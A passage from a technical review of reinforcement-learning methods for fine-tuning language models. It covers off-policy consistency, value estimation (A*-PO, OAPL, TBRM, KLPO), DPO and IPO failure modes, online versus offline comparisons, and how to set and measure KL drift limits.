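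With more than two responses per prompt, an average over the group can stand in for c. Ritter and colleagues place AGRO and the objective used for Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, in this category. There are two averages to choose from:

L_variance = average of ( R(y) − group mean of R )²

L_mean-score = average of ( R(y) − group mean of r )²

AGRO minimises the variance loss, while Kimi K2's objective subtracts the mean score. Zhang proves that the variance loss equals REBEL's loss averaged over all pairs in the group, up to a constant factor. Given enough samples, the variance loss reaches zero only when R is the same for every response, which means the policy is the tilted policy.

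The mean-score loss has a different minimum. If the base policy generates a large batch in the running example, the mean score is 0.7, which is 0.58 below the exact constant. The policy that minimises the loss on this batch gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.22, 0.41 and 0.37, compared with 0.14, 0.30 and 0.56 under the tilted policy. On fresh samples the error would cancel on average, as APA's does, so the choice of average matters mainly when a run reuses samples or trains on old ones.

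### Which updates leave the optimum in place

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, work out when training on old samples can be correct. They study updates in the direction

average of w(y) × ( R(y) − b ) × ∇log π(y)

where the samples come from any fixed sampler, w is a weight for the whole response, and b is a baseline for the prompt. They call an update consistent if it averages to zero at the optimal policy. An inconsistent update pushes the policy away from the optimum even after training has found it.

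They prove that an update of this form can be consistent in only two ways:

- The weight is proportional to the optimal policy's probability for the response divided by the sampler's. Old samples then stand in for fresh ones, and any baseline works.
- The objective includes a KL penalty, and the baseline at the optimum equals V*. R(y) − b is then zero for every response, so it doesn't matter which policy wrote the samples.

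Without a KL penalty, only the weights can work, because the best policy in the running example always answers C and no single baseline makes the terms for A, B and C all zero.

Whole-response weights are impractical for long responses because each weight is a product of token ratios. Suppose the log-ratios of 1,000 tokens vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their sum has a standard deviation of 3.2, and the formula used earlier for AWR gives an effective share of samples of exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

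The variance loss satisfies the KL condition. At the optimum, R equals V* for every response, so its group mean is V* too, whichever policy generated the group. The mean score generally differs from V*, so the mean-score loss isn't consistent on old samples.

Consistency guarantees only that the optimum is a fixed point of training, not that training will reach it. The result also assumes that a response depends only on the policy's own tokens. If the model calls a tool whose output varies at random, R is no longer constant at the optimum and the KL route fails. The theorem does not cover PPO and GRPO, which clip a separate ratio for each token.

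### What the data must cover

A fixed batch can't tell apart two policies that differ only on responses it doesn't contain. Cao and colleagues show how this limits the variance loss. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the policy that minimises it on n prompts falls short of the best J by at most a constant times

(H + B) × √( (1 + C) log(N/ζ) / n )

Here H is the highest possible total reward, B is the largest absolute value of β times a log-ratio, and N is the number of policies under consideration. C, which measures coverage, is the largest χ² divergence from the sampler, summed over token positions, of *any* policy under consideration.

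For two policies π and μ, the χ² divergence is the sum of π(y)²/μ(y), minus 1. Relative to the base policy in the running example, a policy that always answers A has a divergence of 1, and one that always answers C has a divergence of 9. The divergence is infinite for a policy that writes something the sampler never writes. A language model can learn to write almost anything, so this condition is very hard to meet with a fixed dataset.

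Lowering the baseline weakens the requirement. If b is the group mean of R minus a small shift δ, the update equals the variance-loss update plus δ times the ordinary fine-tuning update on the sampled responses. The added term raises the probability of responses in the data and lowers the probability of those outside it. Cao and colleagues show that, under further conditions, the result is the same as choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function consistent with the data, which offline reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism.

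The new bound depends only on how well the data cover the policy used for comparison. The trained policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. For n prompts with m responses each, the shift in the theorem is (m − 1)/(2m√n), which is only about 0.0044 for 10,000 prompts with eight responses each.

The mean-score loss happens to have a similar effect. When the sampler is also the reference policy, the group mean of R is on average the mean score plus β × KL(π_old ‖ π). Leaving out the KL term lowers the baseline by an amount that starts at zero and grows as the policy diverges from the sampler. The theorem doesn't cover a shift that changes during training, but this shift may be one reason the simpler baseline works in practice.

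These bounds assume that the scores are correct, so this kind of pessimism protects against gaps in the data but not against a reward model that gives a bad response a high score.

### Estimating the optimal value from samples

Another option is to estimate V* directly. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so with G such responses the estimate is

V̂ = β log( (1/G) × Σ exp(r_i/β) )

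Suppose a program scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and two of eight responses are correct, so the mean score is 0.25. The table shows the estimate V̂ at three values of β, and the combined probability that each target gives to correct answers. The last column shows the sum of the target probabilities of all responses when the group mean replaces V̂.

| β | V̂ | Target probability of a correct answer | Sum of targets with the group mean |
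|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 48% | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 71% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | Over 99.9% | 452 |

At β = 0.1, a correct answer has an estimated advantage of 1 − 0.86 = 0.14. Dividing by β gives a log-ratio of 1.39, so correct answers become four times as likely and their share rises from 25% to almost 100%. With the group mean as the baseline, the advantage is 0.75 and the target log-ratio is 7.5. No policy can reach that target, because it would make correct answers about 1,800 times as likely.

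V̂ tends to be too low. Although exp(V̂/β) is an unbiased estimate of Z, Zhang notes that taking the logarithm biases the estimate downward. The error is worst on hard prompts. If the model answers correctly 5% of the time, eight samples all fail with probability 66%, and the estimate is then 0, while the true V* at β = 0.1 is 0.70. A learned reward can make this worse because its rare high scores may have no upper limit.

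Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use this estimate in a two-stage method called A*-PO. In the first stage, the base policy generates eight responses to every training prompt, and V̂ is computed once from their scores. In the second, the current policy generates one response per prompt and the learner minimises

L_A*-PO = average of ( R(y) − V̂ )²

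with the base policy as the fixed reference. Their guarantee requires the base policy to have at least some minimum chance of solving every prompt. They consider this reasonable because they don't expect training to solve problems on which the base model fails 50 times out of 50.

In OAPL, Ritter and colleagues adapt the loss to old samples. The reference policy is the sampler, which stays frozen while the learner makes L updates. The learner's weights then replace the sampler's, and the learner discards all stored responses because each V̂ is valid for only one sampler. OAPL needs no importance weights or clipping. Its reference moves with every synchronisation, and it has no penalty for drift from the base policy.

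The derivation uses a single coefficient, but in practice both methods use a large β₁ to estimate V* and β₂ = 0.001 in the loss. With two correct responses out of eight, A*-PO's β₁ of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.48 and OAPL's β₁ of 1 gives 0.36. Both are closer to the plain mean of 0.25 than to 1.00, the exact value at β = 0.001. The mismatch should matter little in A*-PO, which trains on fresh samples. In OAPL, an estimate that is too low adds a pull towards the sampler, much like the pessimistic shift, and this may help keep training stable on old samples.

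### Learning the constant

A separate network can also learn c, but Ritter and colleagues point out that training one takes a lot of computing resources. Trajectory Bellman residual minimisation (TBRM) avoids the extra network by treating the language model's logits, the raw numbers behind its token probabilities, as soft values.

For each token, TBRM takes the difference between its logit and the value that the logit should have, which is the reward for the token plus the soft value of the next position. It adds these differences up over the response and squares the total. When each position's soft value comes from the same logits, nearly all the terms cancel, leaving

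L_TBRM = average of ( R(y) − V_logits(prompt) )²

where V_logits is the soft value implied by the logits for the first token. This works with a single response per prompt. Cao and colleagues prove that if the network can adjust V_logits freely for each prompt, TBRM and the variance loss have the same optimal policies.

### Replacing it with a KL term

Zhang uses the constant that best fits the current policy in KL-regularised policy optimisation (KLPO). For any policy π, the value of c that minimises the squared error on the sampler's responses is

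c = mean score + β × KL(π_old ‖ π)

In this method, the sampler π_old is also the reference policy. The constant changes during training and equals V* once π reaches the tilted policy. In the running example at β = 1, the mean score is 0.70 and the KL divergence from the base policy to the tilted policy is 0.58, for a total of 1.28.

For whole responses, this is the variance loss again, and it still needs several responses per prompt. With only one, the group mean of R is that response's own R, so the loss is always zero. The formula is more useful for single tokens. Advantages average to zero under the sampler, so only the KL term remains, and the learner can compute it from two next-token distributions:

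L_KLPO = average of ( A − β log(π/π_old) − β × KL(π_old ‖ π) )²

APA's approximation, Z = 1, becomes less accurate as the policy moves towards its target. In the earlier example with two equally likely tokens, advantages of ±0.5 and β = 0.1, the KL term is 0 at the start of the first round, which matches Z = 1. It should rise to 0.43 by the time the policy reaches its target, but APA leaves it at 0.

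KLPO doesn't need a critic either. Zhang proves that the response's final score can replace the advantage if the learner subtracts from each token's gradient, ∇log π, the average of that gradient over the sampler's next-token distribution. The replacement adds noise but no bias, even when tools return random outputs. Storing the sampler's whole distribution for every token takes a lot of space, so Zhang suggests estimating the average from a few extra tokens drawn at each position. These must be independent of the token in the response, because reusing that token would make the correction cancel the gradient.

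Like APA's, KLPO's token-level target does not account for the penalty for later drift. Its reference also changes with the sampler, so samples from different checkpoints have different targets, and a network trained on a mixture learns a compromise between them. Zhang gives proofs but no experiments.

### Changing the target

Advantage Matching, from Do and colleagues, replaces APA's advantage with the soft advantage, which subtracts the cost of later drift and needs no normaliser:

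L_AM = average of ( β log(π/π_ref) − A_soft )²

When the samples are fresh and A_soft is accurate, the loss has the same average gradient as −J. APA's loss has this property only for each token separately.

Their main experiments use a different loss, however:

L_tested = average of w(y) × ( R(y) − mean score )²

The weight w(y) is the current policy's probability for the whole response divided by the sampler's, and the learner treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. Apart from this weight, the loss is the mean-score loss. The weights make the loss consistent by the first of Cao and colleagues' two routes, and its average gradient is then the policy gradient of J. The experiments therefore test a weighted whole-response policy gradient more than the soft-advantage target.

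Do and colleagues tried a version with the soft advantage and the same weights. It averaged 41.5% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.2% for the loss above. With β = 0.001, the two baselines differ by only 0.001 points of reward per nat of the sampler's drift, so the gap in scores could easily be due to chance.

### Results on maths and code

The experiments on A*-PO, OAPL and Advantage Matching all used rewards from programs that check maths answers or run code against tests. They show how well each method optimises a reliable reward, but not what happens when a learned reward diverges from true quality. This matters most for OAPL, because a developer who used it with a reward model would need to add a limit on drift from the base policy.

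Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. These are the results for the largest model, which solved 62.8% of the test problems before training:

| Method | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Training time (hours) | KL from base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.4 | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2 | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6 | 14.7 | 0.124 |
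| A*-PO | 76.2 | 11.0 | 0.078 |

A*-PO's training time includes its first stage. On the two smaller models, its accuracy was about the same as the other methods', so its clearest advantages are speed and low drift. GRPO used only two responses per prompt, which makes its baseline noisy. In a longer-context test with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, A*-PO took 49 hours and GRPO took 90. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 21.6% for A*-PO, 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO.

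Brantley and colleagues also varied the estimate of V* when training the 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy improved as the number of first-stage responses rose from one to about eight, then levelled off. It also improved as they lowered β₁ from infinity, where the estimate is the base policy's mean score, until β₁ reached 1/8. This is the most direct evidence for estimating V* instead of using a mean. Since the estimate doesn't affect the average gradient on fresh samples, the benefit probably comes from lower noise. Lowering β₁ raises the estimate, which brings it closer to the trained policy's current average score, because that policy scores higher than the base policy. Skipping prompts on which all eight responses failed cut training time by 28% without reducing accuracy.

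Ritter and colleagues tested OAPL on old samples by training Qwen3-4B-Thinking on maths and synchronising the sampler every 50 updates. The GRPO baseline used samples at most one update old, with importance weights to correct for differences between the generating and training software. Over three runs, OAPL scored higher than GRPO on all three competition benchmarks, whether each model had one, five or ten attempts at a problem. GRPO's responses became much less varied during training, while OAPL's did not. OAPL also trained stably with synchronisation every 100 updates. The researchers tried four combinations of β₁ and β₂ for OAPL and reported the best, which may have given it a small advantage.

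For code, Ritter and colleagues started from the same 14-billion-parameter model as DeepCoder, an open model trained with a modified GRPO. They used OAPL to train for one pass over a fixed set of responses, then generated a second set from 4,000 prompts and trained for four passes over that. The policy was therefore up to about 400 updates ahead of its sampler. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder with about 200,000 training responses instead of 650,000. Some of DeepCoder's responses had a shorter length limit, and counting those as half reduces its total to about 580,000. Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints and couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so the saving in samples is better established than any gain in accuracy.

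Do and colleagues compared Advantage Matching with several methods on five combinations of model and task. They trained LoRA adapters and used 16 responses per prompt for every method except TBRM, which followed the settings in its own paper. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six maths or five coding benchmarks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, code |
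|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8 | 35.7 | 33.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 |
| GRPO | 20.6 | 38.8 | 40.2 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.7 | 38.7 | 41.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| TBRM | – | – | 41.0 | – | – |
| Advantage Matching | 22.8 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 69.7 | 73.7 |

Advantage Matching beat the best alternative in every column, though only by 0.9 to 2.0 points. TBRM has only one result because its training collapsed on the other maths models with every setting Do and colleagues tried. Adding written solutions to the training data raised Advantage Matching's score on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 45.3%, but the other methods didn't train on those solutions. On the general Qwen2.5-7B model, adding the solutions slightly lowered Advantage Matching's maths score.

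## Training on preference pairs with DPO

REBEL cancels the normaliser by comparing two scored responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same cancellation but doesn't need the scores. It trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, as if the policy were the reward model, so training needs no separate reward model, critic or newly generated text.

### From the reward-model loss to the DPO loss

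Rearranging the log-ratio equation for the tilted policy gives the reward:

r(y) = β log(π_tilt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so β log Z cancels. Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log(π_tilt(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π_tilt(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)) )

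In the running example at β = 1, the tilted policy's log-ratios for C and B differ by 2, as their scores do, so the formula predicts that C is preferred to B 88% of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues put the network in place of the tilted policy and maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices:

L_DPO = −average of log σ( β × (log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l) )

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with β times the log-ratio, called the implicit reward, as the score. The DPO paper proves that this form loses no generality: for any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect preferences between responses.

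The constant cancels when DPO compares two complete responses to the same prompt. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that it does not cancel for individual tokens or reasoning steps, because there it depends on the text so far.

For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

−β × σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) × ( ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) )

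where r̂ is the implicit reward. The last factor raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one. As in reward-model training, the middle factor is the predicted probability of the wrong outcome. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference, and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the language model could degenerate.

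The DPO recipe assumes that the reference policy wrote both responses in each pair. If another model wrote them, the first step is to fine-tune on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference policy.

### What β does without fresh samples

In PPO, β scales the penalty for drift, which is measured on text the policy has just written. DPO doesn't sample from the policy, so it doesn't measure that drift. Its β only sets how large the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses must be before the pair has little effect on the gradient. The pair's gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05 when the gap reaches 29 nats at β = 0.1, but only 6 nats at β = 0.5.

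Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show when this amounts to a KL penalty. Near the start of training, the loss for a pair with gap g is approximately

log 2 − βg/2 + β²g²/8

The middle term pushes the gap wider, and the squared term limits it. If both responses are sampled from the current policy, the squared term's average gradient is proportional to the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). If they are sampled from the reference policy, this holds only while the two policies are close.

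The reason is that the gap stays the same when both log-ratios fall by the same amount. On fresh samples, the average gradient penalises such a fall because the responses that gained the lost probability appear in the samples, but a fixed dataset may not contain those responses. In an example with four possible responses, Nguyen and colleagues found that the squared term's gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient when β was high. At low β, the two gradients diverged quickly and could point in opposite directions. They address this by giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write.

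### A pair whose responses both become less likely

Before training, both log-ratios for a pair are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The table shows three ways to reduce the loss on one pair to 0.05 at β = 0.1.

| Log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected | β × gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | −20 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 0 | −30 | 3 | 0.05 |
| −10 | −40 | 3 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the policy is about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response than it was before training. The loss is still as low as in the second row, and the gradient's weight has fallen to 0.047, so further training on this pair will do little to make the chosen response more likely again.

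The probability of a chosen response can fall a long way through small changes to each token. If the response has 100 tokens, a log-ratio of −10 means each token has lost about 10% of its probability on average. Any one long response also has a tiny base probability, so lowering it frees almost no probability for other responses. The fall matters because the network uses the same weights for all text, so similar responses are likely to become rarer too.

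In practice, the chosen responses often become less likely during training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, saw this in every type of run, most sharply in those that trained only on fixed pairs. Policies trained on their own samples also became less likely to produce the chosen responses, but wrote better ones. Whether the fall is a problem therefore depends on which responses become more likely instead.

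### Where the lost probability goes

The preference pairs may not determine the probability of every response. Suppose that every pair in the running example compares B with C. The data then determine how much more likely C should be than B, but A can have any probability without changing the loss. A reward model trained on the same pairs would also have to extrapolate A's score. With PPO, however, the policy would sample A if A became common, and the KL penalty would then discourage the increase.

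In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) build a proof on an extreme case in which the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never writes a third. If the only training pair ranks the first response above the second, a policy can minimise the DPO loss by writing the third response 90% of the time and the first 10%. The optimal policy for the KL-penalised reward would never write the third response.

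Real networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data. The reward model also scored some missing responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that the probability a preferred response loses during DPO can go to responses with the opposite meaning. They trained three language models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Other cases were harmless, such as when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" and the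 probability of "Yes" moved to variants such as "yes".

They trace this to the vectors a language model uses to score possible next tokens. A DPO step raises the scores of tokens whose vectors align with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remainder may point towards a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning. For longer responses, a similar analysis of the network's internal representations gives a score for how much training on a pair is likely to lower the probability of its chosen response.

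The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose responses were most similar by their score prevented this, and worked better than the common remedy of adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses.

### IPO's finite target

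DPO has another problem when the labels for a pair all agree. The Bradley–Terry formula reaches a probability of 100% only at an infinite difference in reward, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever β is. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues use, it is

L_IPO = average of ( β × (log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l) − 1 )²

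For a single label, the best gap is 1/β. The pair above has a gap of 30, so its IPO loss would be 4, which is higher than the starting value of 1, and training would pull the gap back towards 10. The next table shows the best gap at β = 0.1 when many people label the same pair.

| Labels that favour the first response | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 22 | 8 |
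| 99% | 46 | 9.8 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, which puts every pair in the last row. How large the gap grows under DPO then depends in large part on the learning rate and the length of the run.

Kim and colleagues credit IPO with keeping KL regularisation effective, but its loss limits only the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. If the target gap is 10, log-ratios of −40 and −50 minimise the loss just as well as 10 and 0. Razin and colleagues saw chosen responses lose probability under IPO too, and Tang and colleagues' IPO runs on fixed pairs eventually over-optimised.

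### Online DPO and the value of fresh samples

Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs generated during training. The current policy generates two or more responses to each prompt, a reward model or another judge ranks them, and the policy takes a DPO step on the resulting pair. Iterative DPO does this in large batches, one per round. Unlike standard DPO, both methods require generating text during training and, usually, training a reward model, but neither needs a critic.

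It isn't obvious why training on new responses ranked by a reward model should help, because the reward model learns from the same human labels that DPO uses, so its rankings add no information about what people want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training through a reward model and training directly on the labels lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. Their experiments and those of Tang and colleagues hold the loss fixed, which isolates the effect of the samples.

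Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss throughout. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgement and relabelled four public datasets with it. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these labels. In the online runs, they trained a proxy preference model of the same size on the labels and used it to rank the current policy's responses. For a given amount of drift, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best checkpoints were better on all four datasets, though only slightly on two of them. This happened even though the researchers tuned the settings only for the offline runs.

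They then tested several explanations:

- Variety of responses. Training a new policy on all the pairs from an online run, in random order, hardly helped except on chat data. Light shuffling did no harm, so samples can be somewhat old.
- Quality of responses. Pairs written by the final online policy, which was much better than the starting one, gave only a small improvement. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better.
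- The form of the loss. On two of the three datasets they tested, the gap remained when they simply fine-tuned on the better response of each pair.
- Model size. The gap narrowed only slowly as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters.

The results suggest that a pair teaches most while the policy is still likely to write responses like it.

Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss to train Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In their "online" runs, they refreshed the data only once. The starting policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the summaries that a reward model scored highest and lowest formed a preference pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training raised the win rate by 10 to 12 percentage points over offline DPO with the same settings. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human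 labels.

Choosing the extremes of 25 samples also widens the contrast within a pair, so using fresh samples may not account for the whole gain. In another experiment in the same paper, the fixed dataset already consisted of the starting policy's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o, and offline DPO did about as well as online DPO from the same start. Much of the first-round advantage may therefore come from using responses that suit the starting policy. A second round, starting from the offline DPO policy, still helped.

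Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that a rule for recognising a good summary may be simpler than a policy for writing one, and so easier to learn from limited data. Searching for a policy that satisfies this rule then excludes many policies that fit the preference pairs but produce poor summaries. They support this by showing that an ordinary reward model predicts unseen preferences better than a DPO policy's implicit reward does, even when both start from the same network and train on the same data.

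The theory predicts no gap between online and offline training when judging a response is as hard as writing one. On two-word summaries, online training added only about one point. It added nothing when the true reward was overlap with a particular reference summary, which a judge can't measure without knowing the reference. The gain on two-word summaries may also be small because very short responses leave fewer alternatives that the training pairs don't cover.

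### DPO against PPO and GRPO

Comparisons of DPO with PPO vary both the loss and the samples, so they can show which method works better but not why. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. A year later, Xu and colleagues found PPO better after tuning it with normalised advantages, large batches and a slowly updated reference policy.

They trained Llama 2 7B on the Helpful and Harmless dataset and included iterative DPO as an intermediate case. A separate reward model, used only for evaluation, gave DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. By this measure, moving to newly generated samples closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4's judgements suggest a smaller share. It preferred PPO to DPO by 42% to 30%, and PPO to iterative DPO by 36% to 28%; the rest were ties. PPO scored 0.706 even without tuning, so tuning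 doesn't explain its lead here.

On a safety dataset, DPO did much better when the data matched the starting policy. It produced safe responses 55.4% of the time when the starting policy had never trained on that dataset. Fine-tuning the policy first on the dataset's safe responses raised this to 71.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% and was much more helpful. Xu and colleagues' most one-sided results came from programming contest problems, of which DPO solved none. The rewards there came from test cases, so these results are weaker evidence about learned rewards.

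Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on five preference datasets, using the same pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. These are the average scores across their set of 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
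| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, but switching datasets changed the DPO score by up to 6.3 points. On average, PPO led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, while DPO led by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO's 2.3-point average lead in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. With Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO averaged 64.9, which rose to 65.8 when PPO used a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

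Comparisons from 2026 haven't settled whether PPO or DPO works better. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), PPO averaged 4.94 and DPO 4.70 on SmolLM-3B, but DPO averaged 6.45 and PPO 6.23 on Llama-3.2-3B. GRPO was within 0.1 points of DPO on both models. Differences this small give little reason to choose one method over another.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports larger differences that depend on the starting point. The table gives each model's win rate against the original instruction-tuned model on the Helpful and Harmless data, excluding ties.

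| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO from the original model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward from the original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward after fine-tuning | 73.8% | 75.9% |

DPO gave no improvement when it started from the original model. After fine-tuning, DPO did best on Qwen, but the fine-tuning had already produced most of that gain. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that DPO needs a starting policy close to its data.

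*Ultra-DPO* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO at matched drift, again on Helpful and Harmless. DPO won more comparisons while drift was low. As drift grew, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell, although DPO kept getting better at predicting which of two unseen responses people preferred. GRPO's reward and win rate rose together throughout the range tested. Tang and colleagues also found that better predictions didn't mean better writing, as their offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while their online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses.

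### Which one to use

DPO is a sensible choice for a developer who has good preference pairs, wants a modest change to the model and can't generate many responses for training. The starting policy should be able to write responses like those in the data, and fine-tuning it on the chosen responses first can help. Pairs with nearly identical responses are worth filtering out. Because accuracy on held-out pairs can keep rising as the writing gets worse, the developer should choose a checkpoint by comparing the responses each one generates. If the model becomes much less likely to produce the chosen responses, it is worth reading samples to see what it writes instead.

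Online or iterative DPO suits a developer who also has a reliable reward model or judge and can generate new responses. In some experiments, one round of new responses gave most of the measured benefit, so it makes sense to try one or two rounds before building a fully online system. The DPO loss uses only the ranking of the two responses, but REBEL, a close alternative, also uses the difference in their rewards.

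Optimising an explicit reward with PPO, RLOO or GRPO makes more sense than DPO when the policy has to move far from its starting point, because a KL penalty can then track drift on the policy's own responses. These methods can also use prompts that nobody has labelled. Ivison and colleagues used prompts from a school maths dataset and a 70-billion-parameter reward model to raise accuracy on that dataset's test from 46% to 62%. None of these comparisons included APA, so they give no direct evidence on whether it would beat DPO.

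## Choosing, measuring and enforcing the drift limit

A developer who optimises an explicit reward has to decide how much drift to allow, which policy to measure it from and where in the training code to put the penalty. The placement matters because some ways of adding the penalty don't restrain drift at all, and one can make it worse.

### A fixed price or a budget

A fixed β sets the penalty per nat of drift, so the amount of drift depends on the rewards. A drift budget instead sets the amount of drift, and β has to be adjusted to meet it. At the exact optimum, both methods can specify the same policy. In the running example, a budget of 0.70 nats gives the tilted policy for β = 1, and 1.88 nats gives the one for β = 0.5. A budget is easier to reuse because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, though a sensible size does depend on the reward model's training data.

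Ziegler and colleagues' controller adjusts β to enforce a budget, but it reacts slowly to sudden jumps. Lambert notes that later work on constrained reinforcement learning used PID controllers, which also respond to how fast the error is changing. A simpler method is to train at a fixed β, save checkpoints and keep the last one within the budget. Lambert reports that developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed β, or to none. The TRL library no longer includes its adaptive controller, and open-instruct, another training library, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

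With either approach, measured drift is an average over prompts. An average of 10 nats could mean that nine prompts in ten have drifted by 1 nat and the tenth by 91, so the spread is worth logging too.

In *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, Fan, Wei and colleagues vary the coefficient from one response to the next, setting it to β₀ − A, where A is the response's advantage. In their language-model runs, β₀ was 0.04 and they clipped A to between −0.04 and 0.04, so the coefficient stayed between 0 and 0.08. GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1, so about 97% of them would be clipped if they are normally distributed. In effect, the rule drops the penalty for better-than-average responses and doubles it for the rest.

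Fan and colleagues report better results than GRPO with a fixed coefficient when training Qwen models against a 2-billion-parameter reward model. But the rule is risky with a learned reward, because a response that the reward model overrates gets a high advantage and so avoids the penalty that should guard against such errors.

### Which reference policy, and which unit

For a learned reward, the best reference is usually the policy that generated the responses in the reward model's training data, which is often the base policy. If another model generated the responses, drift from the base policy is a weaker guide to the reward model's accuracy.

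Penalising drift from the sampler limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not in total. Total drift can also grow when the reference is a moving average or is periodically reset. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a penalty on drift from the sampler for GRPO runs that start from an untrained network and so have no reference model. When the reward came only at the end and was usually zero, GRPO without the penalty got worse as it trained. The penalty helped by keeping the policy close to its training samples, which is a separate purpose from protecting a reward model. A run that reuses samples and has a learned reward may therefore need limits on both per-round and total drift.

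Drift is reported in nats per response or nats per token. A drift of 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. If the policy pads its responses with text to which it and the reference policy assign equal probability, the per-token average falls but the total stays the same.

As described for APA, per-token penalties ignore the drift that a token leads to later. A whole-response penalty includes this drift but is noisier for long responses. When responses are fairly short, the whole-response penalty is the safer choice for a learned reward because it discourages tokens that lead to text the base policy would rarely write.

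### Three ways to estimate KL divergence

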